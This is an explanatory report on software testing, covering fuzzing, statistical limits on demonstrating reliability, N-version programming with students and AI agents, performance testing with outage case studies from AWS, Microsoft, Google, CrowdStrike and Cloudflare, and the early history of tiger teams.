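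5. If the program crashes, or a checking tool catches it misusing memory, the fuzzer saves the input and reports a bug.
6. If the program took a new branch, or went round a loop a different number of times, the fuzzer adds the input to its collection.
7. The fuzzer goes back to step 3, often hundreds or thousands of times a second.

Step 6 can greatly reduce the number of attempts a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes. A random guess at all four has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. It then needs about 256 attempts for each byte, or about a thousand in total, plus the attempts that change other parts of the file.

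OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016, does this for open-source software. It covered 1,320 projects in August 2025, and by default it builds and fuzzes the latest version of each one every day. By May 2025, according to Google, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs. Each report includes an input that triggers the problem, so false alarms are rare, whereas AI reviewers produce many. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that Google had also begun attaching AI-written repairs to some reports.

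*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions from 878 projects. The service found bugs at a high rate soon after a project joined, because many were already in the code. But GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that projects enrolled for years can still contain serious vulnerabilities.

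A fuzzer can miss bugs because it reaches only the code that its harness calls. In 2024 Google used AI to write new harnesses and found a memory error in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing harnesses, written by people, could not have revealed it (The Hacker News, 2024). Harnesses can also have bugs. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses that led to 53 proposed corrections.

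### The price of the next bug

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how adding machines affects the search for bugs, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but finding more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines. Each further vulnerability might require twice as many machines as the one before.

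Suppose that a program has a series of bugs, each ten times rarer than the one before, and that a fuzzer triggers the first once in a million inputs. At 1,000 inputs a second, the average wait is 17 minutes for the first bug, nearly three hours for the second, 28 hours for the third, 12 days for the fourth, 116 days for the fifth and more than three years for the sixth. Ten times as many machines would find the same bugs in a tenth of the time, but in any fixed period they would find only about one more bug.

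The measurements fit this pattern well, although real bugs are not spaced so neatly. In 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, the number of additional vulnerabilities found rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines. Böhme and Falk rescaled the times from ordinary runs instead of running thousands of machines. They assumed that coordinating the machines takes no extra computation, so the computation really needed is higher.

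The paper illustrates the result with an imaginary case in which Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and no longer finds anything. Google then switches to 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who uses the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines would then find at most five more. This is good news for Google, because few attackers could afford that many machines. But it also means that when a fuzzer stops finding bugs, the program may still contain many bugs that the fuzzer very rarely triggers.

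A different fuzzer may easily trigger bugs that earlier ones did not. SQLite's developers wrote one that changes the query and the database file together, and it found faults that earlier fuzzers had missed because they changed only one of the two. It runs on about 16 processor cores. After they introduced it, bug reports from outside fuzzers almost stopped.

### Bugs that do not crash

No amount of ordinary fuzzing would find the mistake in the free-delivery line. A fuzzer might try a total of exactly $100 a million times, but it would report nothing, because wrongly charging a customer for delivery doesn't crash the program. Ordinary fuzzing misses many security flaws for the same reason. For example, a website can show one customer another customer's invoices without crashing.

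Such flaws may be very common. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, an AI system from the security company Palo Alto Networks that read the source code of 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 8% were of the kinds that fuzzers are good at finding. The company has not named the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the count. OSS-Fuzz and similar tools had been removing those kinds for a decade before NOVA's scan, so the 8% doesn't measure the share of all vulnerabilities that fuzzers could find.

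Fuzzers also tend to miss bugs that depend on a rare sequence of events. A 32-bit counter that goes up every millisecond overflows after 49.7 days, but an OSS-Fuzz session typically lasts about ten minutes. Bugs that depend on timing are even harder to find. When two parts of a program run at the same time and each performs ten steps, the steps can interleave in 184,756 orders. With 50 steps each, there are about 10²⁹ orders, and perhaps only a few cause a failure. An ordinary test doesn't choose the order, which depends on the operating system and whatever else the computer is doing, so a thousand passing runs may all have tried the same few orders.

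## How much failure-free running would show that software is reliable enough?

Testing can seldom show that a program has no bugs, but its users may only need it to fail rarely. Engineers measure how often a machine fails by running it and counting the failures. They can do the same with software, although it fails for different reasons.

### Random failures in a deterministic program

A program can have a failure rate because its failures are as random as the inputs that trigger them. A sceptic may object that programs don't wear out as pumps do, and that a program is either correct or incorrect because it normally does the same thing every time it has the same input and stored data. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli accepted that programs behave this consistently, but pointed out that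 the inputs come from the outside world. A flight-control program reads its inputs ten or more times a second, and nobody knows when the weather and the pilot will next produce a combination that triggers a bug.

If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, the chance of processing n inputs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small and n is large, this is almost exactly e^(−λt), where t is the running time in hours and λ is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour.

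A program's failure rate depends on how people use it. The midpoint bug in binary search, for example, causes failures only when people search enormous lists.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing. A high failure rate would make that a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians choose a confidence level C, such as 99%, and rule out every rate at which a clean run of t hours would have had a chance below 1 − C. The highest rate left satisfies e^(−λt) = 1 − C, which gives

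λ = −ln(1 − C) / t

The top of the fraction is about 4.6 for 99% confidence and 3.0 for 95%. To show with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 hours, testers therefore have to run it for about 4,600 hours, or 192 days, without a failure. For less than one failure in a billion hours, they need 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or over 500,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives one in a billion per flight hour as the usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

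Other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, which defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, applied the bound to the levels in its 2010 edition:

| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | The 99% figure in years, for one copy |
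|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 | 52 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million | 520 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 5,200 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million | 52,000 |

Each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and running a program for these hours without failure shows only that its rate falls within the range. The standard's own table, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), uses the strict end of each range and so gives 4.6 billion hours for SIL 4. For software that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system, the same calculation uses the number of demands instead of hours.

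A 99% confidence level is less reassuring than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give the program a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without one. After a year without failures, the observer should therefore give it a 1 in 2 chance of another failure-free year and a 1 in 11 chance of ten more.

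### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli used a target of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing, ten times as long as one with a one in a billion chance of failure per hour. Testers can run several copies at once and add up the hours, so the expected wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰ hours divided by the number of copies.

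| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli wrote that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. A single failure is also poor evidence. Suppose the testers want to distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, and will tolerate a 5% risk of rejecting the good one. If they stop at the first failure, they will accept the bad system more than half the time. To cut the risk of accepting it to about 1%, they would have to wait for three failures, which would take an expected 342 years with 10,000 copies running.

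### Fixing bugs along the way

Testers normally fix the bugs they find, and the program then runs longer between failures. Reliability-growth models use these intervals to estimate the current failure rate and predict how it will fall. They can work well for modest targets. Tandem Computers (1996) compared nine such models and found that the simple exponential model gave the most stable and accurate predictions. Littlewood and Strigini trust no model in all circumstances, but say that engineers can learn which to trust for a particular program by comparing several models' past predictions for it.

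Butler and Finelli tested whether such a model could reach one in a billion, using data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected from six programs. The first program failed on 98% of inputs after one bug was removed and on 0.08% after six were removed. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the failure rates implies that each repair divides the rate by about four.

At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission has 360,000 inputs, so the program may fail on no more than one input in 3.6 × 10¹⁴. According to the fitted line, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and testers running inputs at the same speed would need 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues for eleven powers of ten beyond the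 data, which credits the model with more accuracy than the data can show.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times the estimate, which had itself grown. As with fuzzing, the bugs found later are triggered less often, so fixing them improves reliability less.

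E. N. Adams of IBM published evidence of this in 1984. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the bugs in the large systems he studied each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Suppose a product has 1,000 such bugs. One customer will suffer a failure from them about every five years, but 10,000 customers will together report 2,000 failures a year, so the maker keeps hearing of new bugs in a product that each customer finds fairly reliable. Repairing one of these bugs prevents only one failure per customer every 5,000 years, and the repair may introduce a worse bug. Adams concluded that most of the benefit came from repairing a fairly small number of bugs that cause frequent failures and come to light early.

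### Slower systems and faster tests

Butler and Finelli also considered systems that receive inputs less often. What counts is the number of inputs in a mission, and a computer can run through a slow system's inputs much faster than they arrive in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is again one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, the expected time to the first failure falls steeply:

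| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

However, engineers can't choose a slower input rate for a flight-control system. Systems that receive inputs slowly also tend to do more work on each input, and testers still have to check every answer.

Computing has become far cheaper since 1993. If a processor-hour costs one cent, the 4.6 billion hours needed to show a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would cost $46 million, which a large aircraft maker could afford. But most of those hours would have to be simulated. If one real flying hour in a million brings a situation that the simulator never produces, and the program fails in it, the true failure rate is one in a million per hour, however long the simulation runs. With cheap computing,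 the difficulty is therefore showing that the simulator leaves out nothing important.

### Several versions and a vote

Hardware engineers build reliable systems from less reliable parts by installing spares. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million, independently of one another. Two or more will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion, so at one input a second, the chance of a wrong majority during an hour is about 1 in 90 million. Testers could check each version to the one-in-a-million level in 53 days. But if all three versions fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help, and the chance of a wrong majority during an hour is 1 in 280.

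Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

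Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). The agents made 69 attempts, using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculated the expected figure for the original experiment.

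| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

Even the worst of the students' programs was right on 99% of the tests, but on two of the tests, eight programs failed together. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one had overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher does not explain them. Littlewood and Strigini's more general explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. When one version fails on an input, this suggests that the input is hard, so the next version is also more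 likely to fail on it.

Most of the AI agents' shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many measured the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. This agrees with Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), who concluded from the students' programs that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent shared failures.

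Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 trios from the 48 programs and found that voting reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Les Hatton calculated an improvement of five to nine times for the students' programs, according to Daniels and Tudor. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 600 times for the students' programs and over 1,000 times for the agents'.

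Both experiments used one small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to others. Butler and Finelli showed that a project could not confirm by testing that its own versions are more independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably never show two failing together. The project's engineers might then assume independence and claim a failure rate less than 1/300 of the true one.

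### Proven in use

Many products have long service records, and their makers would like to count those hours. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants SIL 3 approval for a safety function that relies on an existing operating system. The client has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function, more than the 46 million required in the table above. But Ladkin and Littlewood write that plugging in such numbers generally doesn't work, because the formula holds only under strict conditions.

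One condition is that inputs in the new application follow the same distribution as those in the record. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical. They give the example of a program that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The service record doesn't contain that combination, because nobody logs maintenance as normal use, but a new application may occasionally produce it. Shape of Code measured a milder version of this effect by rerunning AI-written launch programs on radar points that were closer together. The failure rate rose almost fourfold, whereas a new set of random points from the original distribution changed the number of detected faults by 10% to 20% at most.

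The record must also include every failure, even those that another fault concealed, and the software must not depend on anything that the logs leave out. The developer of one moderately critical program assured assessors that the program did not use satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Finally, one run must not affect the next. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so the whole period from start to shutdown counts as a single input. The client's 100 million hours therefore contain far fewer than 100 million runs, and it is very unlikely that any two are exactly the same.

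Daniels and Tudor think that these conditions seldom hold and that failure rates for software mislead people. In one of their examples, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016 and runs for 35,040 hours without failing. The zero-failure bound then gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once per 7,600 hours, but it fails the next day. In another, a program with a 16-bit counter works 65,535 times before it fails. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions exclude both programs because neither has a constant chance of failure. The two papers agree that the method can work for simple protective functions that keep no memory of earlier use or return to a known starting state each time. They disagree mainly about how much other software can meet the conditions.

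### What other evidence can add

Assessors don't approve critical software on test hours alone. They also know who wrote it, how they wrote it, and how the company's earlier products have performed. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier belief with new evidence, to work out how much this knowledge helps. In their example, the program needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and testers have time for only 1,000. After a failure-free test, an assessor can conclude that the program meets this requirement only by starting from a belief that is almost as strong. In one case, the assessor had to start with a 45.8% chance of a million failure-free hours, and the test raised it to 50%.

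A company's past success can't easily justify such a starting belief. If a development method has produced n highly reliable programs out of n, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the chance that the next will be equally reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new program falls short. Companies also rarely know that all ten earlier programs met such a strict target, and nobody has a good measure of how similar a new program is to the old ones. Combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judge that it is still not enough to show ultra-high reliability.

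### Moderate targets and claims of perfection

These results do not rule out measuring more modest levels of reliability. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Thomas (2020) objected to colleagues who dismissed the whole subject of software reliability. If users can tolerate one failure in 1,000 hours, he wrote, about 200 days of failure-free testing will give 99% confidence, provided that the test conditions are close enough to real use and the testers notice every failure. They must repeat the test after any change to the program, unless they can prove that the change doesn't affect reliability. He thought serious difficulty begins at about one failure in 10,000 hours with more than 90% confidence. Showing that rate with exactly 90% confidence takes 23,000 hours, or about two years and eight months on one machine.

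Designers can also build a plant that doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, calculated how likely three systems are to get through their whole service lives without a failure: a nuclear protection system that has to act twice a year for 30 years, a critical system on all 400 aircraft of one type, and a critical system installed in a million cars.

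| System | Uses in its service life | Chance of no failure at 1 in 1,000 uses | At 1 in 10 million | At 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection | 60 | 94% | 99.9994% | over 99.9999% |
| Airliner type | 3.6 million | almost 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Car model | 3 billion | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5% |

Testers can reach the first system's 94% with 4,600 trials without a failure. To give the airliner type a 90% chance, the software must fail on fewer than one flight in 34 million. Showing that with 99% confidence would take about 157 million test flights without a failure.

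But the software might have no dangerous bugs at all, in which case it will survive any number of flights. If q is the probability of this, and a faulty version fails on each use with probability p, the chance of surviving n uses is

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. An assessor with good grounds for setting q at 90% therefore has the 90% assurance for the airliner without estimating the failure rate. Bertolino and Strigini think most people who approve critical software already reason this way, and see an extra check as raising the chance that no dangerous bug is left rather than as lowering the failure rate.

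A claim that a program is perfect needs different evidence, such as inspections, systematic tests and proofs. Bertolino and Strigini consider the claim plausible for a very simple and thoroughly checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a limit. They also consider it plausible when the claim is narrow, such as a proven claim that a program can never get stuck waiting for itself. They see negligible hope for word processors and large telephone exchanges. Even in the favourable cases, somebody has to justify the probability that the program has no bugs. The natural way is to count how many similar programs had no bugs after the same checks, but Bertolino and Strigini reported that nobody was collecting those statistics.

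We also cannot infer from a high probability of perfection how badly the program will behave if it is faulty. The first software delivered for the Space Shuttle had a bug that upset its synchronisation in more than 1 in 100 start-ups. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a bug that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

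## What does performance testing establish, and why do tested services still fail?

A program that correctly answers requests sent one at a time can still fail when thousands arrive together, because the requests must share processors, memory and network connections. Performance testers therefore send the program artificial requests at a known rate and record how quickly it answers and how often it fails.

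### Load, stress and endurance tests

A load test applies the traffic that engineers expect in service, including the busiest hour. In a stress test, engineers raise the traffic until the system breaks, to learn its capacity and whether it slows down gradually or collapses. An endurance test applies ordinary traffic for days, to catch problems that build up slowly. Suppose a program fails to release 1 kilobyte of memory after each request. At 100 requests a second, it loses 0.7 gigabytes during a two-hour load test, which testers may not notice, but 16 gigabytes in under two days.

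Test traffic comes from other computers, which run scripts that imitate users or replay requests recorded from the live service. This traffic can easily be too light, because many scripts wait for each answer before sending the next request. If the server freezes for ten seconds, 100 such scripts record only 100 slow answers. Real users don't wait for one another, so at 1,000 arrivals a second the same freeze would delay 10,000 of them.

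Test scripts may also spread their requests too evenly. In June 2026 Google's AI service Gemini was unavailable or unreliable for about seven hours. According to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), many rows in a database index held similar values, so traffic concentrated on a few of the database's partitions. A test with the same number of reads spread evenly across all the partitions would probably have passed.

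### Why averages mislead

Testers usually report throughput (the number of requests completed per second), the error rate and the response time. An average response time can hide very slow requests. If 980 requests out of 1,000 take 50 milliseconds and the other 20 take 2.5 seconds, the average is 99 milliseconds, which sounds fine but is not how long any request took. Testers therefore use percentiles. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of requests finish, and here it is 2.5 seconds.

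Even a good 99th-percentile response time may not be enough when one request depends on many servers. Suppose each server answers slowly 1% of the time, and a web page needs answers from 100 servers before it can appear. If the servers are independent, the chance that all 100 answer quickly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of pages are slow.

| Servers needed for one page | Slow pages if each server is slow 1% of the time | Slow pages if each server is slow 0.01% of the time |
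|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% |

More pages are slow when servers slow down independently of each other. If all the servers slowed down at the same moments, only 1% of pages would be slow, however many servers each page needed. With code reviewers and voting programs, by contrast, independent failures are better than shared ones.

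Response times also rise steeply as a system nears its capacity. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random at a single server and take varying times to handle. The average time from arrival to answer is then

S / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average handling time and ρ is the fraction of the time that the server is busy. If S is 10 milliseconds, a server that is busy 80% of the time answers in 50 milliseconds on average. With 20% more traffic it is busy 96% of the time and takes 250 milliseconds, so a good result at one load is a poor guide to a load only slightly higher.

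### What a test costs

A realistic test needs a copy of the production system, machine time and engineers. Suppose a service runs on 500 rented servers at $0.40 an hour each. A full copy costs $200 an hour, so a two-hour load test costs $400 in machine time and a three-day endurance test costs $14,400. Two engineers, each paid $150,000 a year, add about $11,500 if they spend two weeks writing the scripts and studying the results. Keeping the copy running all year costs $1.75 million, as much as the production servers.

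The permanent copy may still cost less than the outages it prevents. CRN quotes an estimate by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, that a minute of downtime can cost $15,000. At that price, the copy pays for itself if it prevents two hours of downtime a year. But the estimate comes from a report on the world's 2,000 largest companies, and Splunk can use it to sell its software. A copy one tenth the size costs $175,000 a year, but engineers then have to assume that the full system behaves like the small one.

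### When a brief overload does not end

Passing a load test is little evidence that a system's answers are right. It also doesn't guarantee that the system will handle the same traffic next time, because the outcome can depend on what happened a few minutes earlier.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) illustrates this with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A background task temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests pile up, users' programs stop waiting and try again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and programs keep retrying. If every request continues to arrive twice, the service can't catch up until the underlying traffic falls below 500 a second or somebody intervenes.

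Engineers call this a metastable failure, meaning that the overload continues after its trigger has gone. A load test at 700 requests a second would pass however long it ran, unless the testers also briefly interrupted the service. The program may not contain a bug in the usual sense, since retrying is a sensible way to cope with a lost message. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues introduced the idea after a decade's experience of running very large systems. They wrote in an abstract quoted by Tanglao (2022) that the root cause is often a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability.

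Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures in depth, at organisations from giant cloud providers to small companies. They classified four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade as metastable.

In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues consider it infeasible to find these weaknesses by testing alone, because there are too many combinations of settings and conditions. If a service has ten relevant settings with five values each, and each combination takes an hour to test, trying them all one at a time would take over 1,100 years. Isaacs and colleagues propose first using mathematical models and simulations to find conditions that look dangerous, then testing those.

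### Outages that outlasted their triggers

AWS had a failure of this kind in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to a race condition, a bug that appears only when events happen in a particular order. Many other services depend on DynamoDB, a database, and find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. Three copies of a program called the DNS Enactor update DynamoDB's addresses independently, so the others can keep working if one fails.

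This time, one copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, a second copy installed a much newer plan. The first copy, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second copy's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan because of its age, which removed every address for the database in that region. Updates normally finish quickly, so an ordinary test would rarely produce this order of events. According to CNN's *How a tiny bug spiraled into a massive outage* (2025), people could not order food, use mobile banking or communicate with hospital networks.

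Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, did not fully recover. The system that manages its physical machines has to renew a "lease" on each one, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all at once, and there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for fixing this. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the computers that run the management system, and the leases were back three hours after the original fault was fixed. AWS already tested its systems at scale, and said afterwards that it would add tests of this recovery process.

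Nearly a year later, a similar loop slowed Microsoft's AI services in Sweden for six hours and made some requests fail. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes how a routine deployment on 29 September 2026 emptied a cache, which stores recent answers so that the backend service doesn't have to work them out again. Two bugs also made most lookups skip the cache, and traffic to the backend rose to about 20 times its normal level. The backend's servers ran out of network connections. An automatic health check restarted servers that could not connect to the database, which left fewer to do the work. Engineers added servers, processing power and memory, but the service recovered only after they changed the health check.

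### A load test on the wrong machines

A Microsoft outage in 2026 involved a bug that load tests are supposed to find. In July Microsoft began installing a software fix on the gateway servers that pass traffic to Microsoft 365, its email and office service. The fix contained a bug that could make tasks wait for one another to release a lock, which allows only one task at a time to use a shared resource. In a statement printed in IANS's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026), Microsoft explained that its test laboratories had used different traffic and mostly weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The more powerful machines failed because their extra cores led to more tasks competing for the lock.

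The update spread around the world over several weeks and ran for more than three months without trouble. On 12 November, American traffic was at its peak, about 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service, and Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, had moved its traffic to them. The combination was within normal operating limits, according to Microsoft (2026), and would have done no harm without the bug. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others, which then failed too. In under two hours more than 80% of the servers were down, and the rest faced about five times their usual traffic.

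iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that waiting traffic immediately overloaded repaired servers. Email was down for almost 24 hours. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) gives an outside estimate of $7 billion in losses and reports that some British health services cancelled operations.

The three quiet months show how the zero-failure bound can mislead. Even a fleet of 1,000 servers accumulates about 2.2 million server-hours in 90 days. If those hours had been independent and typical of later use, they would have shown with 95% confidence that a server fails less than once in 720,000 hours. But none of those hours were under the November conditions, and once those conditions arose, one server's failure made the next more likely.

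Repairs prompted by a test can create a combination of conditions that has not been tested. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a generator test at a British data centre on 14 October revealed problems, and that engineers disconnected one of the site's two power feeds for repairs. Six days later the other feed failed. The controller should have started the generators, but its sensor was on the supply side of the open switch, so it still detected voltage on the disconnected feed. The batteries ran out, the site lost power, and the work that moved to neighbouring data centres overloaded them.

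### Data that no test had contained

Programs also fail under ordinary loads when they receive data unlike anything in their tests. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers that ran its software. The update was a data file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file's format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had a wildcard in field 21, meaning "match anything", so the program never tried to read the missing value. The new file required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

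CrowdStrike had checked this feature several times. The program had passed 12 automated test cases and a stress test, and several earlier files had worked on customers' machines, but these tests and files all had the wildcard in the last field, which avoided the bug. A wildcard is a natural choice for a stress test because it matches everything and so produces plenty of work. A separate validation program approved the new file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. CrowdStrike released the file without first trying it on a small group of customers.

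Google did release its program gradually, but it still failed. On 12 June 2025 a program that checks requests to Google Cloud against customers' quotas began crashing worldwide. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), the faulty code had gone out region by region, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, and none did during the release. When somebody added such a policy with blank fields, Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The code tried to use a missing value and crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google had not put the new code behind a feature flag, a switch for turning it on in a few places first. According to the statement in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, engineers would have caught the problem before customers did if Google had used one.

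Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar outage on 18 November 2025. A program on its servers reads a file of "features", the traits a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated visitors. The file normally had about 60 features and the program had room for 200, so everyday use never came near the limit. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions, which made a query return duplicate entries and pushed the file past 200. The program detected this but had no code to handle the error, so it stopped. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so good and bad files alternated at first. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made the engineers suspect an attack.

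Cloudflare used controlled rollouts for new software but sent configuration files everywhere at once, because attackers change their methods quickly and a slow update leaves customers exposed. Less than three weeks later, another urgent configuration change took down 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) announced that configuration changes would go through controlled rollouts too.

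### Causes and cheap tests

It is hard to say how typical these cases are. Splunk's report, as CRN summarises it, attributes 43% of downtime events to network and IT environment problems, about 30% to cybersecurity and 24% to application or infrastructure failures. These categories don't show which check would have caught the problem, and Microsoft's November outage could fit either the first or the last. Operators' accounts are far more informative, but they cover few events. AWS lists only 18 between April 2011 and October 2025, because it promises public summaries only for events with broad and significant effects.

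In the CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare outages, the program received bad data and crashed instead of rejecting it. Testing for this takes little work compared with a full-scale load test. A programmer can give the program a file with a blank field, an extra field or 201 features and see what happens, without needing a copy of the production system. Such tests would probably have exposed all three bugs, but the companies' engineers evidently had not thought of them.

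Programmers must also decide what the program should do after it rejects the data. On 30 September 2026, some of Microsoft's network gateways could not fetch their configuration after restarting. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded the last configuration that had worked, and their connections came back. Cloudflare's older traffic software also kept running when it received the oversized file, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, which indicates a bot. Websites that blocked bots therefore turned away real people.

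## What do red teams find, and what does a clean report mean?

The engineers behind the CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare outages had not thought to test their programs with malformed data. An organisation can hire a red team, a group of outsiders, to think of such tests and run them. The team can usually demonstrate the flaws it finds, so few people dispute them. A report with no findings is much harder to interpret.

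### Tiger teams

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted one computer in the Pentagon to serve users with different security clearances. The military did not trust operating systems to keep those users apart, so it used separate computers for different levels of secrecy. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) cites an estimate from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) that using separate computers might cost the Air Force $100 million a year. Teams of experts, known as tiger teams, had already broken the security of several systems, including IBM's OS/360.

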